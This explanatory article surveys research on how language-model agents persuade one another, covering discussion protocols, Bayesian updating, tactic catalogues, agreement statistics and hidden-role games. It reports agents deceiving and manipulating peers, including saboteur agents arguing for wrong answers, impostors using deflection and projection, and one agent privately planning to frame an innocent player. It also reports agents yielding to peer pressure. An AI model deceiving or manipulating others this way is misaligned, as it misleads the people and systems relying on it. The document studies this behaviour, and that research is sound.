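# How language-model agents persuade one another: logic, emotion, deflection and information overload

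## What persuasion between language-model agents is

A language-model agent is a large language model (the text-predicting program behind tools like ChatGPT and Claude) that writes messages and makes choices based on a role, a goal and a record of the conversation so far. Developers put several agents together to answer hard questions, check one another's work, bargain for different users or stand in for people in a simulated society. The agents affect each other mainly through text. Researchers who study persuasion between them want to know when a message from one agent, the persuader, changes what another agent, the listener, decides. They also study whether the change was for the better, which is harder to determine.

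### How a discussion runs

Most discussions between agents follow the same steps. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets users configure each one. Each agent starts with a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation and tells it to answer as an educator, a chef, or someone with a certain personality. Another instruction tells it to respond neutrally, work step by step, or be critical of what the others have written. A separate rule sets which messages each agent sees. In the most open arrangement, every agent sees every message, while in a relay each agent sees only the message just before its own. The agents write in turns until a decision rule ends the discussion. They may vote after a fixed number of rounds (three by default), continue until enough of them agree, or give their drafts to a single judge, which picks one or writes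 its own.

The decision rule determines how many agents a persuader must convince. Among five agents, it needs to win over two others under majority vote and all four under unanimity. With a judge, it needs to convince only the judge. The visibility rule can affect how quickly agents agree. Becker and colleagues found that agents reached a majority in 1.75 turns on average when they could all see one another's messages, against 2.61 turns in the relay. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 models, now old, and found that consensus rules did better on questions of knowledge, while voting and judging did better on questions of logic.

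The listener receives other agents' messages as ordinary text in its prompt. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) prints the prompt for one round of a game in which agents vote each other out. The prompt lists the agents still active, the last vote tally and, under a separate heading, the messages from other agents. The agent must answer with a vote, the names of the agents it wants to contact and a message for them. *AgentsNet* (2025) uses a similar loop, repeatedly prompting each agent with the chat history and its neighbours' latest messages. In a negotiation, the agents try to reach a deal instead of voting. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, let two players open a private channel, exchange up to eight messages and agree on terms that neither has to keep.

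### Why a peer's text can change the output

A model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change while agents talk. The model computes the probability of each next word from everything in its context, so a new paragraph from a peer can change its answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Learning without training* (2025) describes it mathematically: a model that reads a passage gives the same output as a model with somewhat different weights would give without the passage, though the actual weights stay the same. The peer's message therefore has no influence on a new conversation that doesn't include it.

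In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, let text accumulate in its context, and asked again to see whether its stated belief had changed. A stated belief is the answer the model gives, and they did not study its internal states. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes after a persuader argues with the model. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, the flip rate was 54.7% for GPT-5 and 24.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, both models from 2025. Even without a persuader, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts on related topics.

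These figures count only changes of position. A moral dilemma has no answer key, so GPT-5's 54.7% could mean that it responds to good arguments or that it gives way to almost any argument.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion by what changes for the listener. In persuasion, the persuader supplies information, arguments or framings, and the listener comes to prefer the action that the persuader wants. In deception, the persuader gives the listener false information, and the listener reasons from wrong premises. In coercion, the persuader threatens and imposes costs, and the listener acts to avoid them. An agent that could lose a tool, fail its task or score badly has a reason to comply, even if it feels nothing.

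The definitions are workable, but their boundaries are vague. Philosophers usually distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, explains manipulation by reference to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and heightened fear as examples of what people ordinarily call manipulative. Smith and colleagues have no separate category for these tactics. They count social pressure as persuasion along with rational argument, so a finding that one agent persuaded another does not show whether the argument was good.

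Deception raises a different problem, because a true statement can deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. In one of the entry's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that the ex has been ill for a fortnight. That is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering. Smith and colleagues check an agent's messages for false claims by looking for statements that the scenario's documents contradict. The documents don't contradict a palter, so it could be counted as persuasion.

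The word "intentionally" is also a problem when the speaker is a program. Smith and colleagues get round it by instructing the agent to deceive, and O'Neill and colleagues by reading the private rationale that the agent writes alongside its messages. (On the traditional account, incidentally, nobody can lie to a robot, because a lie needs an addressee whom the speaker takes for a person. Deception needs only something capable of having beliefs, and is the safer word here.)

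There is no sharp line between coercion and ordinary bargaining. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. The baseline may be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen, and the two can differ. Suppose an agent writes "back my share or I vote against yours". This is a threat if the others could normally count on its vote, but closer to an offer if they could not.

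### Logic, emotion, credibility and ways of avoiding the point

Researchers still use the three kinds of persuasion that Aristotle described in the fourth century BC. A credibility appeal (ethos) rests on the speaker's character, expertise or standing. An emotional appeal (pathos) arouses feelings in the audience, such as fear, sympathy, guilt, hope or trust. A logical appeal (logos) offers evidence or reasoning.

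As translated in American Rhetoric's *Selected Moments From Aristotle's Rhetoric*, logos covers "the proof, or apparent proof", so an agent's argument counts as logos if it looks like a proof, whether or not it is sound. Aristotle also wanted credibility to come from the speech, not from what people already thought of the speaker. That fits agents rather well, since an agent's listeners often know only its name and a one-line description.

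Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, turned the triad into prompts. They told some agents to stress their experience and expertise, others to present structured reasoning with evidence, and others to use vivid language that stirs emotion. All of these agents argued for a wrong answer. "Logical" in such an experiment therefore describes a style, and a successful logical argument may be a well-presented error.

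Other tactics distract the listener from the point. Deflection answers a claim without engaging its substance. Whataboutism is deflection that answers a criticism by pointing to another wrong, usually the critic's own. Information overload gives the listener so much detail that it cannot check the claim or find what matters. Aristotle already complained that earlier handbooks taught techniques for "speaking outside the subject", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*. Modern catalogues list many more tactics.

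### A shared problem, a negotiation, a game with hidden roles

The same message can be useful in one setting and harmful in another, so it matters what the agents are there to do.

When agents work on a shared problem with a right answer, the honest agents share the goal of finding it. In an experiment by Ko and colleagues, one agent reads the answers and reasons of five peers, joined in random order, before it decides. Some of the peers are saboteurs, and because each question has one verifiable answer, the experimenters can measure the damage directly as lost accuracy.

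In a negotiation, the agents' interests partly conflict. *Cooperate to Compete* is a Risk-like board game in which each of four players has a secret objective of conquering two regions, and only one player can win. Players need allies and may lie to them. Economists call such talk "cheap talk" because it is free and commits nobody to anything. The final deal has no correct answer to check it against, but many claims agents make while negotiating, such as "I have no interest in your border", are true or false.

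A game with hidden roles has a correct answer, which is who is on which side, but the rules give some players a reason to hide it. In Werewolf, for example, a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and the rest try to vote them out, so deception is part of playing well. An agent that lies fluently in Werewolf has shown that it can lie, but we should be cautious about concluding that it would lie while helping someone with ordinary work, such as editing a spreadsheet.

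An invented example shows the tactics side by side. Four agents, one each for model training, customer support, evaluation and data cleaning, must divide 1,000 hours of computing time for the coming week. An equal split would give each agent 250 hours, and a proposal needs three votes to pass.

The training agent makes a logical appeal: "Last month's run took 380 hours. This one is the same size, so with 250 it stops about two thirds of the way through." The support agent makes an emotional appeal: "People have waited days for an answer, and some of them are frightened. Please don't make them wait another week." When someone points out that the evaluation agent left 90 of its hours unused last week, that agent replies with whataboutism: "Training wasted 200 hours in March and nobody complained." The data agent uses information overload. It posts a list of 140 jobs with file names, memory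 use and queue times, and asks for 350 hours without mentioning that half of the jobs have already finished.

The labels alone do not show which of these messages deserves weight. If the training agent made up the figure of 380, its logical appeal is a deception. The support agent's plea includes a fact that should carry some weight, the length of the wait. Even the whataboutism is useful if the agents are deciding whether to apply one rule to everybody. A standard for help and harm has to be based on what a message gives the listener reason to believe, rather than on its style.

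### How far a message should move a listener

Bayes' rule supplies the standard. Write $C$ for a claim and $m$ for the arrival of a message. In odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(C \mid m)}{P(\text{not } C \mid m)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(m \mid C)}{P(m \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the message. The first term on the right is the odds before the message, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

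Suppose the data agent is 80% sure that the training run needs 380 hours. Those are odds of 4 to 1. The support agent's plea would arrive in the same words whether the run needed 380 hours or 200, so its likelihood ratio for this claim is 1 and the data agent should not move at all. (For a different claim, that support is short of capacity, the same plea might have a ratio above 1.)

Now the evaluation agent produces a log of a similar run that finished in 300 hours. Suppose such a log is half as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds then fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the data agent should now be 67% sure of the claim. In the next round the evaluation agent cites the same log again, and then the support agent quotes it. If the data agent halves the odds each time, they fall to 1:2 and it ends up only 33% sure, although it has seen no new evidence. That figure would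 have been correct if there had been three logs from separate runs, each informative in its own right. The data agent has to work out whether a message contains new evidence or repeats old evidence, and a prompt that simply strings messages together may give it little help. Experiments are needed to find out how real models handle repetition.

A speaker's interests affect the same ratio. If the training agent would ask for 380 hours whatever it needed, the request alone has a ratio of 1, and only the record behind it can count as evidence. When the agents' interests overlap, a statement with no record behind it can still be informative, because the speaker also loses if the group plans badly. That is why cheap talk can influence even perfectly rational players, as O'Neill and colleagues note.

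Language models behave somewhat as if they followed this rule. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 sample answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist, into the context of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They fitted an equation that adds up evidence as the logarithm of Bayes' rule does, and its predictions on held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. With more samples, the model's answers changed slowly at first, then abruptly, then levelled off. A listener in a discussion might likewise look immovable until shortly before it changes its answer. But the good fit does not show that the model weighs evidence correctly, because a listener that treated every repetition as new evidence could produce a similar curve.

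A single case cannot show whether a listener updated well, because a listener can reason soundly from a misleading log and reach a wrong answer, or accept a bad argument and reach the right one. Experimenters therefore compare accuracy before and after discussion over many questions. A flip rate alone is not enough, because it measures how often listeners change their answers, not whether the new answers are more accurate.

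### What a group loses when its members copy

Persuasion also has a cost that no single listener can see. Take five agents that answer independently, each right 70% of the time, and let the majority decide. The group is right when at least three of them are:

$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 \approx 0.84$$

The vote is right 84% of the time because the agents' separate mistakes often cancel. If all five copy one speaker who is right 70% of the time, the group's error rate nearly doubles, from 16% to 30%, even though no individual agent has become less accurate.

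Very little copying is needed to reduce the group's accuracy. If one agent copies the speaker and the other three stay independent, accuracy falls to 78%. If two agents copy, the speaker's answer always has three of the five votes, so the group does no better than the speaker alone, however carefully the other two agents think.

The calculation overstates how accurate a vote is in real groups, because five copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and so are not fully independent. It also leaves out what agents can gain from discussion. They may each become more accurate by exchanging evidence, and copying a speaker who is right 90% of the time would beat the independent vote. If discussion leads all five agents to a single answer, that answer has to be right more than 84% of the time to beat a vote taken before the discussion.

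## How tactics are catalogued and labelled

To count tactics, researchers first make a list that defines each one, then tag every passage that fits a definition with a label such as "emotional appeal". A large study can produce thousands of conversations, so many researchers have a language model (the model judge) do the tagging and people check a sample. The results depend heavily on the list, because passages that count as deflection under one list can fall outside the definition in another.

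### The main catalogues

*Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) lists 25 persuasion techniques for a game in which agents try to work out which player is secretly killing the others. Three of them, Appeal to Logic, Appeal to Emotion and Appeal to Credibility, are Aristotle's logos, pathos and ethos. Many of the others are ways for a suspect to dodge blame, including Distraction (diverting attention from oneself or from the actual issue), Projection (accusing others of one's own faults) and Information Overload (giving excessive detail to confuse others and keep them from spotting inconsistencies). A few, such as Appeal to Rules (citing the game's rules to support one's innocence), make little sense outside such a game.

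The psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles describe why people comply with requests. People tend to return favours (reciprocity), stick to positions they have taken (commitment), do what others do (social proof), defer to experts (authority), agree with people they like (liking) and want what is running out (scarcity). *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) applies the principles to posts that agents write in a simulated social network. None of the six covers deflection, or evidence and reasoning as such. An argument from data can count as authority if it cites an expert, but otherwise it may not fit any of the six.

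Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, built a finer scheme for 1,017 conversations in which one person asks another to donate to the charity Save the Children. Starting from Cialdini's principles and a 1967 list of 16 ways to gain compliance, they collected 45 candidate strategies. They merged those that proved hard to tell apart in a pilot, such as moral appeals and appeals to values. The final scheme has 41 strategies in 11 categories, plus nine labels for greetings and other routine talk. It separates guilt, fear and empathy, where a broader list would group all three as emotion. But the researchers put guilt under "Norms / Morality / Values", reasoning that it works through moral obligation, so counts by category don't show guilt separately.

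*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020), which describes a competition to find propaganda in news articles, defines whataboutism as discrediting an opponent's position by accusing them of hypocrisy without directly disproving their argument. Its list of propaganda techniques has 14 entries, cut from 18. Whataboutism shares an entry with the straw man (refuting a distorted version of what the opponent said) and the red herring (bringing in irrelevant material), because all three were rare in the articles. The researchers also dropped an entry for obfuscation, intentional vagueness and confusion, which was the closest in the original list to information overload. The list has no label for ordinary argument from evidence, because that is not considered propaganda.

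The four messages about computing time from the earlier example would get quite different tags under two of these lists. None of them fits Cialdini's principles well.

| Message | The 25 game techniques | The 14 propaganda techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Training agent: last month's run took 380 hours | Appeal to Logic | no match |
| Support agent: some users are frightened | Appeal to Emotion | perhaps loaded language or appeal to fear |
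| Evaluation agent: training wasted 200 hours in March | Distraction, Projection or both | whataboutism, straw man or red herring |
| Data agent: a list of 140 jobs | Information Overload | no match |

### Where whataboutism goes

The 25-technique list has no entry for whataboutism, so a judge has to label it as something else. For example, the evaluation agent complained about the training agent's 200 unused hours when it had left 90 of its own unused. The complaint fits Distraction because it draws attention away from those 90 hours, and it fits Projection because the agent accuses another of a fault it shares. A sentence can carry several tags, so one whataboutism may add to either count or both.

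Suppose a set of transcripts yields 100 Distraction tags and 60 Projection tags. Anywhere from zero to 160 of these could mark whataboutisms. A model that constantly answers criticism with counter-accusations could therefore produce the same counts as one that changes to an unrelated subject. Counting the whataboutisms would require tagging the transcripts again.

Other lists classify tactics differently. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) has 22 techniques and gives whataboutism its own label. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) sorts 25 techniques into six groups, including Distraction, which takes the focus off the topic, and Attack on Reputation, which targets the participants. *ExTax* (2026) uses the same six groups and puts Appeal to Hypocrisy under Attack on Reputation. A reply such as "You did it too" changes the subject and attacks the speaker's reputation, so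 it could fit either group.

A longer list of tactics doesn't necessarily cover everything in a shorter one. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) matches a 23-technique propaganda list against its own 48 strategies. Among the 48, the closest counterpart to whataboutism is False Equivalence, which fits only partly, and Appeal to Hypocrisy has no counterpart. It is therefore unsafe to add up or compare counts of "deflection" from studies that used different lists.

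### From transcript to tags

Researchers begin by choosing how much text each label covers. Idziejczak and colleagues labelled sentences, Da San Martino and colleagues marked the exact words, and Petrova and colleagues labelled each speaking turn. This choice affects the counts. If an agent writes four sentences of calculation and one that appeals to guilt, labelling by sentence counts logic four times and emotion once, while labelling the whole message counts each once.

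Labelling small units also misses tactics that build up over a passage. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes a sentence-by-sentence detector for six propaganda techniques, which achieved an average F1 score of 0.82. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged passages that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases found.) The researchers had to leave out repetition because it spans more than one sentence. When they tagged phrases instead, F1 was only 0.30. Information overload is difficult to label for the same reason as repetition, since each line of the data agent's job list is harmless by itself.

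The next choice is whether a unit can have several tags. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), the judge decides separately whether a reply contains logos, pathos and ethos, because one reply may both cite statistics and tell a moving story. Petrova and colleagues had the judge pick one category for each turn and then one strategy within it. Their method would record only the factual or the emotional appeal in the support agent's plea, which mentions both a wait of several days and frightened users. Allowing several tags would record both, but longer messages then tend to receive more tags, so the raw counts partly measure length.

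The researchers then write a prompt that gives the judge the definitions and rules. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to deflect 80 claims using whataboutism, ad hominem (attacking the person who made the claim) or a red herring. The judge sees the claim, the response and definitions of the three tactics, but not which model wrote the response or what instructions it had. It writes one sentence of reasoning, then enters a 1 or a 0 in each of eight fields. Three fields record whether each tactic is present, and others record whether the model refused or named the tactic it was using.

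The models that wrote the deflections used a definition in which whataboutism "responds to criticism" by pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, but the judge's definition doesn't mention criticism. Many of the 80 claims, such as that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, don't criticise anyone, so a response could count as whataboutism for the judge without meeting the writers' definition.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), a study of 6,000 conversations, tested three models to choose its judge, the model that labels the tactics. Two experts first labelled 53 AI responses by hand. The researchers then compared each model's labels with the experts', using two prompts and three temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on these responses and also on a set of Reddit comments, though at a different temperature.

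Ideally, the judge should not be one of the models under study, because models tend to favour their own writing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* uses GPT-5.1 as judge for this reason. Idziejczak and colleagues used Gemini Flash 1.5, which was also one of the eight models playing the game. Kanke used two judges from different companies, which should limit favouritism, although each company had made one of the four models being tested.

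Finally, people check the tags. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually full procedure for tagging conversations in which an adviser, usually an AI, argues with a person about a puzzle. Two people independently coded 141 conversations for 50 candidate strategies. The researchers kept the strategies on which the coders agreed reasonably well and grouped them into 14 categories. They compared tags from several prompts and models with the human codes, then had GPT-5.5 tag all 3,563 conversations. They measured agreement on the same conversations they had used to choose the categories, so the figures are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new conversations.

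### What agreement figures measure

The simplest check is the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. This is misleading when a tactic is rare, because two judges who rarely mark it will agree on almost every case. For example, Kanke's "soft refusal" field marks responses that contain a deflection but surround it with disclaimers that undercut it. The two judges agreed on 94.7% of responses, but only about 5% carried the mark.

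Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two judges who each mark 5% of responses at random will both say yes to $0.05^2$ of them and both say no to $0.95^2$, so they will agree on 90.5% by chance. With observed agreement of 94.7%, kappa is $(0.947 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about 0.44, which differs from Kanke's 0.45 because of rounding.

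Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. If $q$ is the average share of responses that the judges mark, chance agreement is $2q(1-q)$, which is only 0.095 here. AC1 is therefore $(0.947 - 0.095)/(1 - 0.095)$, or 0.94, so agreement that looked mediocre on the previous measure looks excellent on this one.

Suppose each judge marks 50 of 1,000 responses as soft refusals. If the judges agree on 94.7% of the responses, they mark about 24 of the same ones, each marks about 26 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 924 or so. They agree very well about which responses are not soft refusals, but when one judge marks a response as a soft refusal, the other agrees less than half the time.

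AC1 can be high even when one judge is useless. If a judge that never marks anything replaced one of the two, it would agree with the other on 95% of responses. The AC1 would be 0.95, slightly higher than the real pair's, but kappa would be 0. Kappa is the better guide for finding individual soft refusals, although it can look alarmingly low when the judges disagree about only a handful of cases.

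Neither statistic measures whether the judges are right, because two models may make the same mistake. Kanke therefore describes the figures as evidence of "reliability rather than validity" and treats the subtler categories as provisional until people have checked them.

Agreement figures can be almost meaningless when a label is very rare or very common. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a human coder and a model judge labelled the same 19 cases. They agreed perfectly on "pivoting", with a kappa of 1, but only one case contained any. On "questions" they agreed in 17 of the 19 cases, yet kappa was 0 because the human had found questions in every case. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) lists a perfect score on another statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for a tactic that neither human annotator found.

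Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Idziejczak and colleagues compared their model's tags with human tags in a random sample of 11 games containing 509 tags. The alpha was 0.56, which means the model and the humans disagreed 44% as much as they would by chance. The model's tags clearly matched the human ones better than chance, but they still often differed.

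A single alpha of 0.56 for 25 techniques doesn't show which ones the tagger recognises. The 509 tags average about 20 per technique, and the rarer techniques must have had only a few. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, the two experts' kappa was 0.85 when all their decisions were pooled but 0.60 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that they agreed less on the rare ones. The tagger could likewise perform poorly on Information Overload or Projection without this showing in the overall alpha. The alpha also measures only how well people agree with the model. Without knowing how well people agree with each other on these 25 definitions, we can't tell whether the disagreement comes from the tagger or the definitions.

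The figure for Cialdini's principles looks much better. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, two people judged 87.3% of the classifier's labels correct. Each read 50 messages and assessed six labels per message, one for each principle, making 600 judgments in all. They confirmed "present" and "absent" labels at similar rates, so the high figure doesn't come merely from the classifier labelling most principles "absent". But the annotators saw each label before judging it, and people often accept a plausible suggestion that they would not have come up with themselves. This check can't show how often that happened. The percentage also isn't corrected for chance. If errors were independent, only about 44% of messages would have all six labels right ($0.873^6$).

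In Petrova and colleagues' study, expert review and independent labelling gave very different levels of agreement. An expert who reviewed 100 of the model-made labels confirmed 84. When three models independently labelled all 10,600 turns, all three chose the same strategy for only 34.1% of them, and the kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. One model found guilt in 104 conversations and the other two found it in 35 and 36, but all three found it in only 16.

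Even so, labels this noisy can support a conclusion. With each of the three models as tagger, conversations that contained guilt ended in a donation about 23 percentage points less often than the rest. That makes it unlikely that the pattern came from one model's odd idea of guilt. (It doesn't show that guilt put people off, since persuaders may turn to guilt when someone is already reluctant.)

### Labels that depend on intent

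Some labels depend on the speaker's purpose, which a judge can't determine from the text alone. In the 25-technique list, detail counts as Information Overload only if the speaker gives it to confuse others. Deception has to be deliberate, and Feigning Ignorance requires the speaker to know what they claim not to know.

The data agent's list of 140 jobs is overload if it is meant to hide the fact that half of them have finished. If someone had just asked "Which jobs are on your books?", the same list could be a complete and honest answer. Since length can't distinguish the two cases, a judge could check whether anyone asked for the detail, whether the message starts with a summary, or whether it buries the decisive fact on line 97. But an honest agent that writes badly would fail the same tests. Counts of overload therefore probably include many honest but long-winded messages, especially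 from models that write a lot.

Defining overload by its effect would avoid this problem. An experimenter could test whether the listener can work out how many of the 140 jobs are still running. Overload would then depend on the listener as well as the message, which seems right, since a list that overwhelms a tired person may be easy for a language model. But establishing overload would take an experiment, so nobody could label it from a transcript alone.

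The puzzles that Jones and colleagues used have known answers, which makes false statements easier to judge, and their two coders agreed well on which conversations contained them (kappa 0.76). Agreement was lowest of the 14 categories, at 0.36, for misleading statements, which include true facts used to mislead, omissions and misdirection. The prompt for their final tagger gives "That's a common misconception" as an example of misdirection and "that's a common thought" as an example of acknowledging the other person's view. Whether such a phrase is misdirection depends on what follows it.

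The 25-technique list defines Lying as stating falsehoods, so the label would also cover honest mistakes, such as an agent misremembering which room it was in.

Da San Martino and colleagues included only techniques that a reader can judge from the article alone. They left out card stacking (presenting only the evidence that favours one side) because spotting it requires other sources. This makes labelling more manageable, but it excludes an effective way to mislead without saying anything false.

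Researchers can have agents write a private plan before each message, which is a possible source of evidence that human speakers do not offer. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* compares the principles in each persuader's plan with those in the resulting post. It found that 72.7% of the planned principles appeared in the text. Social proof featured in 84.8% of plans but 49.6% of posts. Labelling error may explain some of the gap, since annotators rejected about one label in eight. Still, a plan to use a tactic is weak evidence that the listener encountered it. The plan is also generated text, and it may not describe what led the model to write the post.

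### When "what about" is whataboutism

Searching for "what about" to find whataboutism also turns up many innocent remarks. *Paying Attention to Deflections* (Phi, Salek Faramarzi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the phrase can suggest a solution, challenge a claim, ask for something more specific or change the subject. In the discussion of computing time, "What about running it at the weekend?" is a suggestion. "What about the 90 hours you didn't use?" is a challenge that bears directly on the evaluation agent's request. "What about the 200 hours training wasted in March?" is whataboutism if it replaces an answer about the 90 hours. If the agents are deciding on a penalty for waste, the same question raises relevant evidence, so a judge needs to know what the agents were discussing to label it correctly.

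Whataboutism can also occur without the phrase "what about". One commenter on a news video about a death at a far-right rally in Virginia asked readers to imagine how the left would have excused an Islamist attacker. Nobody had criticised the commenter, who was raising the accusation pre-emptively. Phi and colleagues often found this pattern, although whataboutism is usually defined as a response to criticism. Other cases are debatable. In response to a video saying that Russia was not winning in Ukraine, a commenter wrote that Russia was bombing buildings four miles from the centre of Kyiv and asked how close the Ukrainians had got to Moscow. The dataset labels this whataboutism, but it looks at least as much like counter-evidence.

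Three annotators labelled the comments after watching the whole video or reading the whole Twitter thread. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.65 on 1,642 YouTube comments and 0.75 on 1,202 Twitter replies. Each Twitter reply answered one tweet, which probably made it easier to see what the writer was avoiding.

Software did considerably worse. BERT, a small language model from 2018, had an F1 of 0.48 at detecting whataboutism in YouTube comments. Phi and colleagues raised this to 0.58 by training the model to contrast whataboutisms with other comments, which they selected using the model's attention instead of sentence similarity. The improved detector still missed 47% of the whataboutisms, and 37% of the comments it flagged were not whataboutism.

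Current models are far more capable, and Kanke's two judges reached a kappa of 0.84 on whataboutism, but they had an easier task. About a quarter of the responses were refusals, which the judges had to mark as containing no tactic. Almost all the rest were deflections written on request in reply to a single stated claim, and about a third of all responses included the name of the tactic being used. A judge has much less evidence when an agent says "what about March?" forty messages into a negotiation.

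## Deflection in hidden-role games and on request

A transcript rarely shows whether a speaker changed the subject on purpose. Hidden-role games make this easier to judge because experimenters know which agents have something to hide. Experimenters can also ask a model to deflect and see what it writes.

### Finding the impostor

*Among Them* is a text version of the video game Among Us for five agents, one impostor and four crewmates. They move between 14 connected rooms, where the crewmates have tasks to finish and the impostor can kill a crewmate or pretend to work. Agents see only what happens in their own room. When one of them reports a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote on whom to remove. A tied vote removes nobody. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks, vote out the impostor or last until the 40-round limit. The impostor wins once only one crewmate remains.

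The agents' instructions gave them the rules and their roles but suggested no persuasion techniques. The eight models, all from 2024, came from four families, with a smaller and a larger version of each: Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each model played 20 games against every other model, half of them as the impostor, and ten against itself, for a total of 640 games. The crewmates won 61% of them. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the most successful model was one of the smaller ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 100 of its 150 games.

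A model judge attached 23,571 tags to the discussions, about 37 per game. The agents used 22 of the 25 techniques on its list, all except humour, sarcasm and self-deprecation. The most common were Appeal to Logic and Shifting the Burden of Proof, which means demanding that others prove their innocence instead of presenting evidence against them. Crewmates appealed to logic and credibility much more often than impostors did, while impostors used more distraction, projection and deception.

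Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a crewmate who accuses someone of murder is innocent of it and so cannot be projecting. The figures for distraction are more informative, since an honest player can also change the subject. They suggest that impostors avoided the point more often, although the tags were only moderately reliable and don't separate whataboutism from other ways of avoiding the point.

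In 31 games the impostor gave itself away by saying that it was the impostor or that it had faked a task, but the crewmates noticed in only eight. In one of those eight, the impostor began its alibi with "As Dave the impostor". When the others pointed this out, it said this was "just a meta-discussion about how I would respond", but they voted it out. An impostor could therefore survive without any skill at deflection.

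### Why persuasive players lost more often

Players who used more persuasive phrases were more likely to lose. The correlation between the number of phrases and winning was −0.237. Squared, that means about 5.6% of the variation in results goes along with the number of phrases. Longer output also went with losing, but the correlation was only −0.070, or about 0.5% of the variation. The output count probably includes the agents' private plans as well as their messages, since Llama 3.1 8B produced 12.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) over its 150 games, which is a lot for a few short discussions per game.

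These correlations do not show that persuasion backfires, because players under suspicion have to defend themselves and may lose anyway. Suppose half of all impostors come under suspicion. The suspected impostors make ten persuasive remarks each and win 20% of their games, but would have won only 10% if they had kept quiet. The other half make two remarks each and win 60%. The impostors who persuade more would then win a third as often as the others, even though persuasion doubled their chances.

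The players' roles could produce the same pattern. Impostors lost most of their games, so if they also used more persuasive phrases than the average crewmate, using those phrases would correlate with losing even if the phrases had no effect.

To find out what a tactic does, experimenters need to compare the same player in the same position with and without it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with the game Werewolf in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*. They ran 30 seven-player games and saved the state of play at the start of each day. Then they replayed each day with one player's messages reworded, for example in simpler vocabulary or a friendlier tone, but with the same claims and reasons.

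In 4,335 replays, rewording did not measurably change how much the other players trusted the speaker. No effect on votes held up after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. When they replayed days unchanged, 14–16% of the votes still changed, because the model behind the agents doesn't always give the same response to the same prompt. Someone comparing one original game with one altered game could easily mistake this noise for the effect of a tactic.

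The experiment tested wording, so it doesn't show what happens when a player avoids the subject. Li and colleagues considered a style in which the speaker only hints at an accusation, but they left it out of the replays because the hints didn't preserve the original meaning. One rewrite replaced a direct accusation with "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." Two researchers both judged the meaning intact in only 8% of such rewrites.

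### When deflection looks like guilt

Agents in these games sometimes treat deflection as evidence against a player. In one game run by Li and colleagues, an agent urged the sheriff, whose vote counts extra, to have a player executed for "deflecting attention onto P4". This suspicion may come partly from the agents' instructions. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), a variant of the game, prompts villagers to look for "inconsistencies, deflections, or suspicious patterns".

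A dishonest agent can exploit other players' suspicion of deflection. *Even More Deception* (2026) quotes the private reasoning of an agent that was secretly trying to make the village lose. It planned to get an innocent player voted out by presenting that player's protests as "panic/deflection (classic wolf behavior)". Because an honest defence can look like deflection, agents that punish deflection may also punish innocent players for defending themselves.

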